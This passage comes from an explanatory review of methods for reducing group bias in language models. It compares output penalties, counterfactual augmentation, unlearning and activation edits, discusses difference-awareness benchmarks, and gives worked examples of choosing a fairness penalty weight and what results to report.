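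The output penalty may also have made the vectors of paired words nearly equal. At λ = 1, the difference between an occupation's distance to male words and its distance to female words fell from 0.528 to 0.002, although the penalty has no term for word vectors. A model can satisfy the penalty most easily by giving paired words equal output vectors, but then it cannot use context to choose a pronoun. Qian and colleagues did not test sentences in which the context determines the gender. They suggest a future version that considers context and penalizes only biased uses of gender words.

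### Four methods on a dialogue model

The output penalty is also one of the four methods that Barikeri and colleagues tested on the 117-million-parameter version of DialoGPT. They measured bias with stereotyped comments from Reddit. For example, they took a comment that calls Muslims dangerous, made a copy about Christians, and compared the model's perplexity on the two versions. The original model significantly favoured the stereotyped comments about Jews and Muslims over the copies about Christians. It had no significant bias on race, gender or sexual orientation.

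They debiased the model separately for each kind of bias. To see whether it was still useful, they trained each version to track what a user has asked for in a conversation, such as a booking. The original model scored 0.944 out of 1 on this task.

| Method | Removed bias against Jews | Removed bias against Muslims | Lowest task score, and the bias treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output penalty | No | Yes | 0.687 (race) |
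| Equal distance from stereotyped words | Yes | No | 0.688 (gender) |
| Removing the group direction from stereotyped words | Yes | Yes | 0.881 (Muslims) |
| CDA | Yes | Yes | 0.946 (sexual orientation) |

Only two methods removed both religious biases, and only CDA did so without lowering the task score. Barikeri and colleagues conclude that debiasing generally preserved the model's abilities, except for two scores near 0.69 that they say need further investigation. The two scores are almost identical despite coming from different methods and different biases. In both cases, the classifier may have failed to learn the task and given nearly the same answer every time, which would be a fault in training rather than a gradual loss of ability.

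Where the original model had no significant bias, all four methods tended to push it in the anti-stereotypical direction. The model became more likely to associate "nurse" with "father" or "criminal" with "caucasian", and in a few cases the new bias was statistically significant. Debiasing a model without first measuring its bias can therefore introduce a new one.

### Matching predictions across groups

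The methods that researchers proposed for language models in 2025 and 2026 mostly act on predictions or internal activations rather than on word vectors. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, fine-tune a model so that prompts differing only in the group lead to the same predictions. Another language model helps write the prompts, which describe situations such as a young woman who works in a hospital. If the n versions of a prompt give the next-word distributions p₁ to pₙ, with average p̄, the loss is

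(1/n) × Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p × log(p/q)

If the groups are equally likely, this loss equals the information that the group word gives about the next word, which was about 0.1 bit in the earlier example of "sweet", "funny" and "evil". Reducing the loss to zero would therefore make the next-word probabilities the same for each group in these prompts (response convergence), even though the word vectors remain distinct.

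Lan and colleagues measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which test how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its alternative; the ideal score is 50%. For Llama 2, the gender score fell from 60.3 to 54.1 on CrowS-Pairs and from 70.6 to 55.5 on StereoSet. Its race score fell from 67.6 to 55.6 on CrowS-Pairs and from 63.0 to 53.2 on StereoSet. Its average on GLUE, a collection of language comprehension tasks, went from 52.3 to 52.0. For GPT-2, the gender score on StereoSet fell from 65.6 to 54.1, and the GLUE average fell from 73.2 to 72.7.

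Correcting gender and race bias also changed scores for groups that the training did not address, sometimes for the worse. The age score in the language model BERT rose from 55.2 to 63.2, and the disability score in the French model CamemBERT rose from 62.1 to 77.3, both moving further from 50. Even when a score improves, the text itself may improve little. Asked to continue a sentence about a Black man's Sunday, the original Llama 2 wrote that a white police officer had killed him. After debiasing, it wrote that he had had a serious accident and was in a coma. Lan and colleagues count this as progress because the harm is no longer attributed to an attacker.

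Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, tested the penalty of Qian and colleagues on LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. The test questions name two people and often give too little information to choose between them. One describes a grandson and his grandfather booking a taxi and asks who was uncomfortable with the phone. The bias score for such questions is

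(stereotyped answers − opposite answers) / all answers

so it is 0 if the model names both people equally often or always replies that it can't tell. Saito and colleagues fine-tuned the model on similar questions, either with the correct answers or with its own predictions from later steps as a guide. They did this with and without a penalty on unequal probabilities for group words. The original model's average score over 11 kinds of bias was 0.171.

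| Fine-tuning | No penalty | Log ratio (Qian and colleagues) | Distance from equal probabilities | Variance of log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On correct answers | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| On the model's own predictions | 0.108 | 0.096 | 0.015 | 0.054 |

Most of the improvement in the first row came from training on correct answers, and the log-ratio penalty added little. This doesn't show that its formula is worse than the other two, because Saito and colleagues applied it only to the two people named in each question, while they also applied the others to a list of 159 groups of words. They used all three penalties only on questions without enough information to answer, where equal probabilities are appropriate. This avoids the main risk of the original version, which is that it also penalizes preferences the context justifies.

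The debiased models showed no significant loss in following instructions or in general knowledge, and training on correct answers did not harm performance in school mathematics. But each result comes from a single training run, and the training questions resembled the test questions. Before debiasing, scores changed by more than 40% when Saito and colleagues varied text-generation settings, such as how many words the model fills in at once, even though the model's parameters, including its word vectors, stayed the same. Debiasing lowered the scores, but they often still depended on these settings.

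### Unlearning, filtering and edits to activations

Unlearning methods train a model to forget something specific. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed one such method, BiasUnlearn, in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*. It combines three losses. One lowers the probability of stereotyped sentences, another trains the model on sentences that contradict the stereotype, and a third keeps its predictions on unrelated text close to the original ones. If the StereoSet score for a type of bias falls below 50, the program swaps the two sets of sentences for that bias to avoid teaching the model the opposite prejudice.

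They compared BiasUnlearn with CDA, with BiasEdit, which edits the model's parameters, and with two methods that work during text generation, Self-Debias and CAFIE. Self-Debias uses the model itself to detect biased words and makes them less likely. CAFIE runs the model on versions of the prompt about other groups and adjusts the probabilities to make them fairer. In the table, the bias score is the overall StereoSet score, and the language score is the share of cases in which the model gives a meaningful word a higher probability than an irrelevant one.

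| Method | Mistral 7B, bias score | Mistral 7B, change in language score | Llama 3 8B, bias score | Llama 3 8B, change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.2 | – | 67.7 | – |
| CDA | 47.6 | +1.7 | 55.2 | +4.3 |
| Self-Debias | 54.5 | −33.0 | 57.5 | −35.8 |
| CAFIE | 63.9 | −5.4 | 64.4 | −5.1 |
| BiasEdit | 45.9 | −13.6 | 45.2 | −26.1 |
| BiasUnlearn | 49.9 | −1.4 | 51.7 | −0.4 |

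Of the methods that intervene during generation, Self-Debias reduced bias but badly damaged the models' language, while CAFIE did less damage but hardly reduced bias. CDA and BiasUnlearn both trained on sentences from StereoSet, where CDA looks nearly as good as BiasUnlearn. CrowS-Pairs is a better test because neither method trained on it. On CrowS-Pairs, Mistral's religious bias score rose slightly with CDA, from 69.5 to 71.4, and fell to 51.4 with BiasUnlearn.

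BiasUnlearn also only slightly lowered the scores of the two models' chat versions on MT-bench, where another model grades answers out of ten. The scores fell from 6.60 to 6.49 and from 7.83 to 7.68. However, a bias score of 50 doesn't show that a model is neutral, because the model could strongly favour the stereotyped sentence in half of the cases and its opposite in the other half.

FairMed changes a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a particular input, without changing its parameters. In *Fairness Mediator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) first collected up to 1,000 prompts, such as "The violence was carried out by a", for each kind of bias. For each layer, they trained a small network to predict from the activations how likely the model is to name each group next. During use, FairMed adjusts the activations in selected layers step by step until the predicted probabilities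 are closer to equal.

On four chat models from the LLaMA family, FairMed reduced bias in question answering by up to 84% on average for questions that contain the answer and up to 80% for questions that do not. Preparing it took 2.3 minutes, compared with 908 minutes for CDA. Xiao and colleagues report that FairMed preserved the models' language understanding, while CDA lowered it by 1.8% on average. Like other output methods, FairMed aims for equal probabilities, which suits a question about who committed an unspecified crime better than one in which the text identifies the person.

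These methods cover names, occupations and whole sentences that a list of pronoun pairs leaves out. But none of them pulls paired word vectors together, so their results don't show how the embedding penalty would perform on models of this size. The capability tests that Lan, Saito, Dianqing Liu and their colleagues report mostly check whether answers are correct or sensible, and don't measure how varied they are. A model could keep its scores on GLUE, school mathematics and general knowledge and still give every user the same riddle. BiasUnlearn may do the least harm to variety, since one of its losses keeps predictions on unrelated text close to those of the original model, but that loss would also preserve any sameness in the original's output.

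## How to weigh fairness against diversity

Liu and colleagues advise designers to balance fairness against performance "according to specific situations", but they give no rule for doing so. The supposed conflict between the two rests on an argument that they leave mostly implicit:

1. Group words carry information that a good reply sometimes needs.
2. The embedding penalty removes this information.
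3. Replies to parallel contexts therefore converge.
4. Convergence makes the replies worse or less varied.
5. So fairness costs diversity.

### Testing the argument

Some replies need to depend on which group the question is about. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not to women. A model that cannot distinguish "Could he be drafted?" from "Could she be drafted?" will get one of them wrong, unless it answers both by saying that only men can be drafted.

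Group words also carry information that a good reply should ignore, such as a stereotype, so the loss from removing a group word's information depends on how often that information is useful. Suppose that in a share s of message pairs, no single reply suits both messages. A model that gives both messages the same reply can suit at most one of them in each of these pairs, so at most 1 − s/2 of its replies can be suitable. This limit is 99% if s is 2%, as it might be in small talk, and 70% if s is 60%.

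The second and third premises hold only for messages that reveal the group through nothing but merged words.

The claim that convergence makes replies "worse or less varied" combines two claims that need separate evidence. Convergence makes a reply worse if the lost difference was a fact about the draft, and better if it was an insult. It also removes the variation between groups by definition, but this lowers entropy by at most one bit. Lexical diversity fell in the Twitter model but rose in the Reddit one.

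Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that the embedding penalty costs diversity. The conclusion is about fairness, so it needs the further assumption that a fair model must lose the group information. Whether this is true depends on the definition of fairness:

| A model is fair if | Can replies to parallel contexts differ? | Does fairness cost diversity? |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups have equal averages on chosen measurements | Yes | Not necessarily |
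| Both replies in every pair have equal scores on chosen measurements | Yes, in whatever the measurements leave out | Not necessarily |
| Both messages in every pair have the same distribution of replies | Only by chance, under sampling | It removes all difference between groups |
| Replies differ where the group is relevant and not elsewhere | Yes, and sometimes they must | No, and convergence can itself be unfair |

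The conclusion therefore holds only for the third definition, and only if "diversity" means the difference between groups. Liu and colleagues use the first definition, and Debiased-Chat nearly met it while its lexical diversity rose.

### When the replies should be the same

A job reference should praise two applicants with the same record for the same things. Wang and colleagues argue that fairness often requires different treatment, but even they describe a test in which reference letters for similar applicants should give equal space to topics such as ability and leadership. Merging "he" and "she" still goes slightly too far here, because the letter has to use the right pronoun. A designer could have the model write about "the candidate" and have a simple program insert the pronouns.

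A user's race should rarely matter in library help either. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) tested six models by training classifiers to predict a user's racial or ethnic group from the reply. Random guessing among the six groups would be right 16.67% of the time. Only one classifier did significantly better, with 18.60% accuracy on replies from Llama 3.1. A better classifier might find differences that these missed, but the result suggests that a model can treat users almost identically without merged vectors.

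The strongest practical reason to make equal treatment the default is that it is easy to check. A tester swaps the group word and looks for a change in the reply, and nobody has to decide which differences are legitimate. This default also stops a designer from excusing a prejudice as a relevant difference. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines fairness as behaviour that does not change with a person's identity, except when the identity is relevant to the interaction.

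### When the replies should differ

The exception covers much of law and medicine. For example, US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. A clothing store that bans headwear can therefore forbid an applicant to wear a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. A legal assistant that gave the same answer for both would be wrong about one of them.

A good reply to a question about a wife's abdominal pain considers pregnancy, which would make no sense in most replies about a husband. But many differences in models' medical advice have no such explanation. Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, asked language models medical questions as if they came from patients of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups. The models gave Indigenous and intersex patients advice that was more complex and harder to read, which physical differences between patients do not justify.

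Other differences are harder to judge. According to *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Llama 3 responded differently to Black and White users with the same symptoms on just under half of medical questions. It recommended medical attention more often to Black users. This could be sensible caution if their risk is higher, or it could be a stereotype about Black people's health. We can't tell which from the rates alone. Merging the vectors would remove both kinds of difference if the model learned the user's race from words on the list.

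Both sides can agree about the job reference and the draft, but they disagree about which mistake is worse in unclear cases and about who should decide. Someone who fears that a model will invent reasons to treat people differently will prefer a strict rule of equal treatment, even if it causes some factual errors. Someone who thinks equal treatment leaves existing disadvantages in place will accept more exceptions.

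### A test of difference awareness

Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognize relevant differences between groups "difference awareness". They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on the idea that a fair model makes no distinction between groups. Their own benchmark suite has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Half of the questions in each set require distinguishing between two groups, and the other half require treating them the same.

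Four sets test knowledge of facts about the religions of different countries, the make-up of occupations, US discrimination law, and which religious groups could argue for asylum. The other four require value judgments about which of two assumptions is more harmful, which of two phrases is more offensive, whether an occupation should recruit more people from one group, and who should avoid certain uses of another culture's traditions.

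Every question offers two groups and a third option that treats them equally. Among the 1,000 questions in a set that call for a distinction, let A be the number for which the model picks the right group, B the number for which it picks the wrong one, and C the number for which it chooses equal treatment. Among the other 1,000, let D and E be the numbers for which it wrongly picks the first or the second group. The two scores are

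DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware measures how often the model correctly distinguishes between groups when it should. CtxtAware falls when the model also distinguishes between them when it should not. A model that picks the right group whenever there is one, but never chooses equal treatment, has a DiffAware of 1 and a CtxtAware of 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. Random guessing scores one third on both.

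CtxtAware does not count the times a model picks the wrong group (B), so a tester needs DiffAware as well. A model that picks the right group 300 times and the wrong group 700 times, and always chooses equal treatment when it should, gets a perfect CtxtAware of 1 but a DiffAware of only 0.3.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. On two older benchmarks, where 1 means completely fair, GPT-4o scored 0.97 to 0.99 and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.95 to 1. On the new suite, both rarely scored above 0.75. Models with better general knowledge had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

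The researchers then gave three of the larger models four prompts meant to reduce bias, and DiffAware fell in nearly every case. It fell much more on questions about values, but it also fell on questions about facts. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither men nor women were. The exception was asylum, where Wang and colleagues suspect the prompts made models more likely to grant one group's claim than to deny both.

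One of the four prompts told the model to answer as if the question contained no protected characteristics, so a lower DiffAware score under that prompt only shows that the model followed the instruction. The other three asked only for answers that were unbiased, objective or free of stereotypes. In an informal chat trial, Wang and colleagues asked Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China without relying on stereotypes, and it suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, Oscar Isaac and Riz Ahmed, none of whom is Chinese.

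Three prompts that encouraged difference awareness had the opposite problem. They raised DiffAware on the questions about values, but CtxtAware generally fell because the models also made distinctions where they should not. A general instruction to treat groups the same or differently shifts all the answers in the same direction, and the embedding penalty has a similar effect on every message that contains a listed word.

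Nobody appears to have run the suite on a model trained with the embedding penalty. If such a model had merged "men" and "women" into one vector, it could choose between those two answer options only by their position.

The questions about values are based on opinions that many people reject, such as support for affirmative action. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against averaging the eight scores. They also say they left out medical reasons for different treatment, so the suite is little help with the abdominal pain example.

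### Replies to the benchmark

Later studies differ on why models do badly. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether answering a question correctly required recognizing a difference between groups. Llama 3 8B answered yes in 88.6% of its usable responses, although yes was correct for only half the questions. Its main fault in this test was identifying relevant differences where there were none.

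Pan and colleagues trained the model on explanations of the right answers. Overall accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%, almost entirely because the model learned when to treat groups the same. On questions about values, the share of usable answers that were correct rose from 52% to 97%. Some of this gain may come from patterns in how Wang and colleagues built the questions. In the affirmative action set, every question that calls for a distinction concerns a well-paid occupation and all the others concern poorly paid ones, so a model could learn to answer based on pay.

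As training improved the model's decisions, it also made its explanations more harmful, which matters to anyone who wants replies to differ. Asked whether a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics for a job in religious education, the original model wrongly said no but gave a harmless reason. After the first stage of training, it correctly said yes but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. A further stage of training on safer explanations reduced such cases by 72.6%. On 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, the share of replies that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8% to 77.5%.

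Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They prompted ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to identify which principle applied to a question before answering it. On the four sets about values, this approach gave a higher DiffAware score than all four simpler prompts in 28 of 40 model-set combinations.

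But the first step did not work as intended. Half of the questions required a distinction, but Llama 3 labeled at least 98.9% of the questions in every set as requiring one. A model that always makes distinctions will do well on DiffAware, so the improvement is weaker evidence of judgment than it looks. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' labels with the correct ones or their opposites, the results on two of the four sets hardly changed.

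Tang and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original benchmark, question the measuring method. They asked 13 models the same questions in 22 formats, changing only details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. For a typical model and set of questions, format explained 90% of the variance in DiffAware, and repeated runs explained 10%. Many scores also changed a lot, which the 90% figure alone doesn't show. On affirmative action, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored from 0.02 to 0.83.

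Across all formats, GPT-5.5 had a DiffAware between 0.14 and 0.40 and a CtxtAware of at least 0.957 on questions about harmful assumptions. It rarely picked the right group when the benchmark required a distinction, and almost never made a distinction when none was required. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a DiffAware between 0.51 and 0.64 on the same questions. A user who shares the benchmark's values would want GPT-5.5 to make more distinctions on this topic. In the test by Pan and colleagues, by contrast, Llama 3 needed to make fewer.

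### Sorting uses by whether the group should matter

A designer should decide which replies may depend on the group before choosing a penalty weight. The table gives a rough classification.

| Use | Should the group word change the reply? | Is merging the vectors suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Job references | Only the pronouns | Yes, if a program restores the pronouns |
| Small talk about other people | Pronouns and occasional facts | Perhaps, without pairs such as "bride" and "groom" |
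| Translation | Yes, if the original gives the gender | No |
| Health questions | Medical facts may differ, but not respect or clarity | No |
| Legal questions | Yes, where the law makes a distinction | No |
| Deciding which insults are most harmful | People disagree | Only if the operator has chosen strict equal treatment |

If the group matters but the message doesn't reveal it, the model can cover both cases. Wang and colleagues mention a translation program that offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which can mean either.

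Counterpart data augmentation (CDA) is no safer than merging for legal and medical facts. If the training data include the sentence "Men can be drafted," CDA adds "Women can be drafted." The model can still distinguish the two groups, but it learns something false about one of them.

The classification can also change with the kind of group. Liu and colleagues applied the same formula and penalty weight to gender and race. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that anyone who applies a method from one kind of discrimination to another should explicitly justify doing so. For example, US courts examine an algorithm's use of race more strictly than its use of gender. Calling a Black person "articulate" can be a subtle slight, but the same word may not offend someone from another marginalized group. A test that only swaps the group word and compares sentiment would count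 the two remarks as equal.

### Choosing the penalty weight

A designer has to train models with several values of the penalty weight k, measure the fairness and diversity of their replies, and then choose a model. The value of k doesn't show how much the designer values fairness, because it weights the distance between paired vectors against the prediction loss, and the designer cares about neither for its own sake. There are two common ways to choose among the models.

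A weighted sum gives each model the score

quality − λ × parity gap

and selects the highest. Here λ is the number of points of quality the designer would give up to reduce the gap by one point. The alternative is a constraint, which sets a maximum gap and selects the model with the best replies among those that stay within it.

The following figures are invented to illustrate the choice. A team trains a model once at each of four penalty weights. Judges count harmful replies, such as those that belittle the person. They also count good replies, separately for messages where the group is irrelevant and messages where it matters.

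| Penalty weight k | Harmful, men | Harmful, women | Parity gap (points) | Good replies, group irrelevant | Good replies, group relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 11.0% | 3.0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 7.5% | 8.5% | 1.0 | 79% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 9.0% | 10.5% | 1.5 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0 | 78% | 45% |

The model with k = 0.2 is worse than the one with k = 0.05 in every column. The team can therefore rule it out for any use, but should first repeat the training, since one unlucky run could produce such a result.

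The choice among the other three depends on the use. For job references, suppose the group is never relevant, so quality is simply the share of good replies in the fifth column. For a health service, suppose it is relevant to 30% of messages. Quality at k = 0.05 is then 0.7 × 79 + 0.3 × 76 = 78.1. With λ = 2, the scores are:

| Penalty weight k | References, quality | References, score | Health, quality | Health, score |
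|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 74 | 80 | 74 |
| 0.05 | 79 | 77 | 78.1 | 76.1 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 78 | 68.1 | 68.1 |

The reference service should choose k = 0.5 and the health service k = 0.05, although both place the same value on closing the gap. The reference service prefers k = 0.5 whenever λ is above 1, while the health service would prefer it only if λ were above 10.

With a limit of 1.5 points, both services would choose k = 0.05. If the limit were 0.5 points, only k = 0.5 would qualify, and quality would be one point lower than at k = 0.05 for the reference service and ten points lower for the health service. The health service would do better to look for another method than to accept that loss.

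A weighted sum can miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose the reference service's quality at k = 0.05 were 78.5 instead of 79. This model would beat the k = 0 model only if λ were above 0.75, and the k = 0.5 model only if λ were below 0.5. No value of λ meets both conditions, so the weighted sum would never select this model, although it has a smaller gap than the k = 0 model and better replies than the k = 0.5 model. A limit of one point on the gap would select it.

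A constraint is hard to check because the team can only estimate the gap. At k = 0.05, a test with 10,000 pairs of messages gives a margin of error of about 0.75 points, assuming the two sets of replies are independent. The true gap could be as large as 1.75 points, over the limit of 1.5. With 40,000 pairs, the margin is about 0.38 points, and the model passes.

*Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* describes training Debiased-Chat until it passes a fairness test, which is already a kind of constraint. But the first model to pass may not give the best replies. With fewer messages, a test of statistical significance is also easier to pass, whereas a fixed maximum gap is harder to meet.

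For most public services, a constraint seems better. People outside the team can debate a maximum gap and check whether the model meets it, but few could say what λ should be. The team should also limit the rate of harmful replies for each group. A limit of 9% would exclude the models with k = 0 and k = 0.2 in the example. It would also have excluded the Reddit model trained with the penalty, even though that model had no gap.

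Adding every aim to the training loss may work less well than addressing the aims one at a time. Pan and colleagues tried penalizing toxic language while training their model to make better decisions. The model became less accurate than one trained for accuracy alone, and less safe than one whose harmful explanations they repaired afterwards.

### What to measure and report

A published choice of k should include enough information for a reader with different priorities to choose differently:

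- The rate of harmful replies for each group, with margins of error.
- The parity gap on messages that reveal the group through names, occupations or dialect as well as through the words on the penalty's list.
- The share of parallel contexts that get identical replies. If the system samples its replies, the comparison should follow *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025), which checks whether replies to different groups differ more than replies within one group.
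- Lexical diversity, measured on equal amounts of text and compared with a model that had the same training without the penalty.
- Accuracy on questions where the group matters and on questions where it does not, as two separate figures.
- Results for every value of k, from several training runs and with several prompt formats.
- A judgment about the differences that remain.

The last item needs human judges, who can read a random sample of the pairs in which the replies still differ and write down what fact about the two groups, if any, would justify each difference. *AI's Fairness Problem* (Wang, Phan and colleagues) says that different treatment may be harmful discrimination, a realistic description, or a fair response to past oppression. Judges will often agree that advice about pregnancy is realistic and that giving one group a less readable explanation is discrimination. They will disagree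 more about responses to past oppression, so the team should publish how often the judges disagreed and which rule it followed.
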